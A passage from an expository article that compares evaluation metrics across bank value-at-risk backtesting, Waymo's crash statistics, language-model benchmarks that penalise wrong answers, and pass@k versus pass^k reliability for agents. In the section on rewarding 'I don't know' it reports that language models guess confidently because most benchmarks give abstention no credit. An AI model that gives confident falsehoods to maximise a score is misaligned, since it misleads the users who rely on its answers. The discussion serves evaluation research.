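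These methods work best together. If an update changes only the scores, a silent comparison with the old version may be enough, as long as the same share of examinations still goes to a second reader. If the update changes what radiologists see, or if the service wants to stop reading normal-tagged examinations altogether, the service needs new evidence on interval cancers because the earlier trial tested a different workflow.

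## The same contrast in banking, driving and language models

Banks, driverless car companies and developers of language models also have to choose between scores that rank methods and numbers that reflect the consequences of errors. In all three fields, people count failures over many trials, and the count can mislead them if failures tend to happen together.

### A pass mark for a bank's loss forecasts

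A bank that trades shares and bonds forecasts how much it could lose the next day. Its *value at risk* (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is a *breach*. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 breaches on average.

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) used the number of breaches as a pass mark for banks' own models. Under the current rules, in the Committee's *Internal models approach*, the count determines a multiplier, and a higher multiplier means the bank must hold more capital against losses. The last three columns below show how often a model would land in each zone if its VaR truly covered 99%, 98% or 97% of days. They follow from probabilities in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal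 models approach*.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | 99% covered | 98% covered | 97% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

This is a calibration test at a single predicted probability. Five breaches against an expected 2.5 is an observed-to-expected ratio of 2.

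The amber zone exists because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more breaches, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of those that cover only 97% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4% but increase wrongful acceptances to 37.5%. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the amber zone must therefore show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the penalty.

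The size of the penalty also has a statistical basis. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its VaR by about 13% to cover 99%, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten breaches suggest 96% coverage, which calls for a rise of about 33% and matches the increase from 1.50 to 2.00. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve does, so the correction may need to be larger. Still, a supervisor can explain what the penalty is for, which nobody can do for the difference between an ECE of 0.03 and one of 0.04.

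The rules count a day as a breach if the bank can't calculate its loss or its VaR for that day. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, left patients with unusable photographs out of its sensitivity calculation.

### Breaches that come together

The zone boundaries assume that a breach on one day doesn't change the chance of a breach on another. Suppose a model's chance of a breach is 0.5% on 237 calm days and 10% on 13 turbulent ones. It would average about 2.5 breaches a year, just like an accurate model, even though breaches on turbulent days are ten times as common as they should be. A bank could also have four breaches in one week and stay in the green zone.

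Banks' VaR showed a similar pattern before and during the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily figures from five large US banks. Over the whole period, the breach rate at four of them was not significantly different from 1%. But almost all the breaches came after the crisis began in June 2007. The rates then rose to between 2.7% and 4% at three banks and to 5% and 10% at the other two. Before the crisis, the banks' VaR had been far too cautious, partly because their reported results included fees as well as trading gains and losses.

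O'Brien and Szerszen tested for clustering by checking whether a breach makes another more likely the next day, and whether the gaps between breaches look random. Over the full period, every bank's data failed the check for independence. The banks' forecasts took months to adjust to more volatile markets. A simple statistical model that reacted faster to recent swings had fewer breaches in the crisis, and they did not cluster.

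The Basel count would have done better than the long-run average here because it covers only the latest year. A bank with a breach rate of 10% would have about 25 breaches in a year, which is well into the red zone. But it would reach that zone only after the losses, and the count doesn't reflect how far each loss exceeded the forecast.

In March 2020, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused breaches at many banks at once. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the most important US banks averaged 6.3 breaches in the first quarter. The resulting penalties would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion. US regulators first froze the multipliers, then excluded every breach between 6 and 27 March. British regulators also gave temporary relief (Bank of England, *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary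 approach*, 2020).

There were good reasons to do this. Demanding more capital during a crash can make the crash worse, and Abboud and colleagues found that even the best of their simple comparison models would have had six breaches on a basic portfolio. They conclude that the market was mainly to blame, but note that banks tend to set their VaR cautiously, which may have reduced their breaches and made their models look better than they were. The 1996 framework had allowed for many breaches caused by a single sudden market change, but only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". No one has to make this decision about a research score, because a bank faces no consequences when its model falls in a ranking.

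### From detected objects to avoided crashes

Researchers often score driving software on how well it detects objects in camera images. The software draws a box around each car or pedestrian, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true outline enough. *Average precision* summarizes the share of boxes that are correct across all levels of sensitivity, and researchers average it over object types.

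This score is useful for comparing detectors, but it usually treats a distant parked car much like one that is about to pull out. It also doesn't measure how misses are spread over time. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses pedestrians in 1% of them. If the misses are scattered at random, the detector will almost never miss the same person for a full second. If it instead misses the same one pedestrian in 100 in every picture, perhaps because of dark clothing, the car never detects that person, yet the score can be the same.

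Crashes per million miles measure the whole system, including its braking and route planning. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, or 357 fewer. The approximate counts and rates below are calculated from these figures, assuming the comparison covers all 271 million miles.

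| | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from human drivers | 58 | 435 |
| Waymo | 3 | 78 |
| Human rate per million miles | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Waymo rate per million miles | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Reduction | 95% | 82% |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 85% to 99% | 78% to 86% |

The intervals are rough and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, assuming that the crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly. The interval for serious injuries is wider because it is based on only three crashes.

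Earlier comparisons gave similar results. An analysis of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles through March 2026. These figures aren't independent, because the later totals include most or all of the earlier miles.

### Which human drivers to compare with

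The human crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. People often don't report minor bumps, whereas Waymo has to report crashes to a federal regulator. Waymo estimates that 45% of its reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. It says nobody can yet reliably estimate the human rate for such crashes. Counting them only for Waymo would make it look much worse than it is. According to Waymo (2025), its public data site has focused on the most severe outcomes since June 2025, which reduces this problem but leaves fewer crashes to count.

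A fair comparison also has to account for road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation, as Waymo (2023) noted. Waymo's data site has used a human rate for surface streets, which would be a poor match for miles on motorways. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

The "average" driver is also open to dispute as a baseline, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. If a careful, sober driver had half as many crashes, the expected numbers would fall to 29 and about 218, and Waymo's reductions would still be about 90% and 64%. The airbag result would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high. Disputes about the baseline therefore matter for the size of Waymo's advantage, but only very large errors would reverse it.

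The evidence on deaths is necessarily weaker. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. The company would probably change its software several times over that distance, so the result would describe a mixture of versions.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

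They propose stating a required confidence t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), the same odds that net benefit uses for false alarms. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula).

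Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. One answers every question and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The other abstains on 40 questions and gets 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that always answers | Model that abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 0 |

Guessing raises ordinary accuracy, shown in the top row. If the two models give the same answers to the 60 questions that both attempt, 16 of the 40 guesses on the remaining questions were right, or 40%. Guessing therefore improves the score only when the required confidence is below 0.4. At 0.75, the model that always answers scores lower than one that says "I don't know" to everything, so a user who requires that much confidence would be better off without the model.

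When a model abstains, somebody may have to find the missing answer. At t = 0.5 the cautious model leads by 8 points, but that lead disappears if we deduct 0.2 points for this extra work on each of its 40 abstentions. A hospital would need to count this work, just as it has to count the expert's time when a screening system refers an image.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm differs by problem and user. They allow somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided the question states them. Their score therefore has the form of an application metric, but its threshold doesn't come from any particular use. Stating the threshold lets evaluators check whether a single model adapts to different standards by abstaining more often as t rises.

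Developers can also train models this way. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty during training gives a model one fixed threshold, and proposes a method that lets users vary the target. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

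### Succeeding every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question. This variation matters more for *agents*, which use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The stricter *pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The two metrics can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

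| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in three | 99% | 80% |
| Three successes in three | 51% | 80% |

A programmer who can test each result and try again should prefer agent A. A bank that lets an agent change customers' accounts has only one attempt at each task, and agent B is safer if the bank can tell which tasks that agent will fail. If the bank can't tell, the two agents will make the same number of mistakes on average.

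Real agents show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and failures tended to recur on the same tasks. On another type, GPT-6 Astra's score for at least one success equaled its score for three, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise separates average success from the share of tasks an agent solves on every run.

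Estimates of pass^k need many attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10, for which this estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% and independent attempts would succeed eight times in a row 16.8% of the time. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 0.3% to about 63%.

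METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a related metric: the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the length at 80% success is shorter than the length at 50%. A manager who can't accept one failure in five would have to look at still shorter tasks. Neither length is a pass^k score, because an agent like A and an agent like B could both succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length.

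*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks reliability down further by measuring whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent in outcome, so outcome consistency needs to be reported with the success rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and not combining the measures into one score. The IDx-DR trial also fixed its pass marks in advance.

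Medical benchmarks for language models rarely test robustness or uncertainty. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 of them and found that 50 (89%) had no test of robustness, such as small changes to the wording of a question. They also found that 51 (91%) didn't test how a model handles uncertainty, and 19 (34%) measured only one quality, such as accuracy. A language model made the initial ratings from public documents, and three researchers reviewed and adjusted them, so individual ratings are partly a matter of judgment. But the totals are so lopsided that a few wrong ratings would hardly change the conclusion. The ratings cover only the benchmarks, and a model that does well on a narrow benchmark may still be robust.

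### Where the comparison with imaging fails

In imaging, as in banking and driving, one cause can produce many failures. One faulty camera can affect every patient at a clinic, and one market crash can produce breaches at every bank. One bad update could cause many crashes in a driverless fleet that runs the same software.

A trading bank, however, learns the outcome of every forecast by the next day, and nobody is likely to overlook a crash that causes a serious injury. A screening clinic often doesn't find out whether the system was right. If it copied the Basel rule and counted only the errors it knew about, it could stay in the green zone by never examining anyone the system had cleared.

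Models are easier to compare with humans in medical imaging than in driving. A radiologist and a model can read the same mammogram, so researchers can compare them case by case. Waymo cannot put a human driver through the same traffic its car encountered, so it has to compare the car with an average for other people's trips.

Repeated attempts also mean something different in imaging. An image network normally gives the same output for the same file, so running it eight times would add no information. A closer equivalent to pass^k would be to photograph the same eye eight times and check whether the diagnosis stays the same. This would test the camera and the photographer as well as the network.
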